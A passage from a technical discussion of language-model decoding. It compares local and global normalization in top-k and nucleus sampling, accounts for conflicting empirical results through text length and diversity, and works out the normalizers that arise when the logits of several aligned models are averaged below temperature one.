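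Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*. They generated texts of up to 512 tokens with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and approximated global normalization by running Metropolis-Hastings chains with 500 candidates each. They then compared the texts with human writing from the web using MAUVE, a similarity score. Global normalization scored worse for most settings of top-k and nucleus sampling. They concluded that the distortion is an important part of why these decoders work.

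Kempton and Burrell reply that the two sets of results are compatible. MAUVE rewards diversity as well as quality, and Gareev and colleagues compared the methods at the same $k$, where global normalization gives less diverse text. Kempton and Burrell compared them at the same entropy. They suspect that length matters most, because in some settings the globally normalized texts were shorter by a factor of nearly four. Global normalization favors shorter texts here for the same reason as it does with several models.

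The reply explains the disagreement but doesn't make the shorter texts irrelevant, because anyone who samples from the globally normalized distribution gets its lengths too. Kempton and Burrell's experiments test only how probability should be divided among texts of equal length. Having people judge texts from both methods, with the same distribution of lengths, would separate the two effects. Such a comparison would also need to check how much of the distortion the chains correct. If the distortion in the Pythia experiments was similar to that of Llama 2 at $k=5$, 500 candidates would have corrected only part of it, mostly by selecting the shorter texts that $q$ already produces.

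### Lessons for several aligned models

The formulas also apply to several models, but the sizes measured with a single model do not. When two models have weights that sum to one, any step at which they give the same next-token distribution has $z=1$, however uncertain they both are. The 20 nats measured at a temperature of 0.86 come entirely from uncertainty, so they can't be used to estimate how far $q$ is from $p$ for two specialists trained from the same reference.

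Uncertainty does matter again when developers sample from averaged logits at a temperature $\tau$ below one. The exponents then sum to $1/\tau$ instead of one, and the step normalizer becomes

$$z(h)=\sum_v\prod_i\pi_i(v\mid h)^{w_i/\tau}.$$

At $\tau=0.7$, two models that each give 50% to the same two tokens have $z\approx0.74$. At a temperature of one, two equally weighted models would have the same normalizer if each gave about 84% to a different token. Lowering the temperature could therefore add a large distortion to a combination that is nearly exact at a temperature of one. It also changes the target. For exact specialists, the corresponding product over whole responses is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/\tau}e^{r_w(y)/(\beta\tau)}$, which sharpens the reference model along with the reward, unlike the optimum under a weaker KL penalty.

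The accuracy gains of Karan and Du and the disappointing results of Talwar and colleagues are weak evidence for or against the sequence-level mixture. The power distribution treats a model's own log probability as the reward, and mathematics tests measure only how well that reward predicts correctness. With exact specialists, the user chooses the rewards, and $p$ is optimal for them by construction.

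As with sharpening a single model, any gains from correcting averaged logits would be hard to attribute. A sampler designed to make this correction could raise rewards merely by favoring certain kinds of responses, such as short ones, without sampling from a distribution close to $p$. Comparing it with a simple selection rule that uses the same number of tokens, and reporting response lengths, would help detect this.
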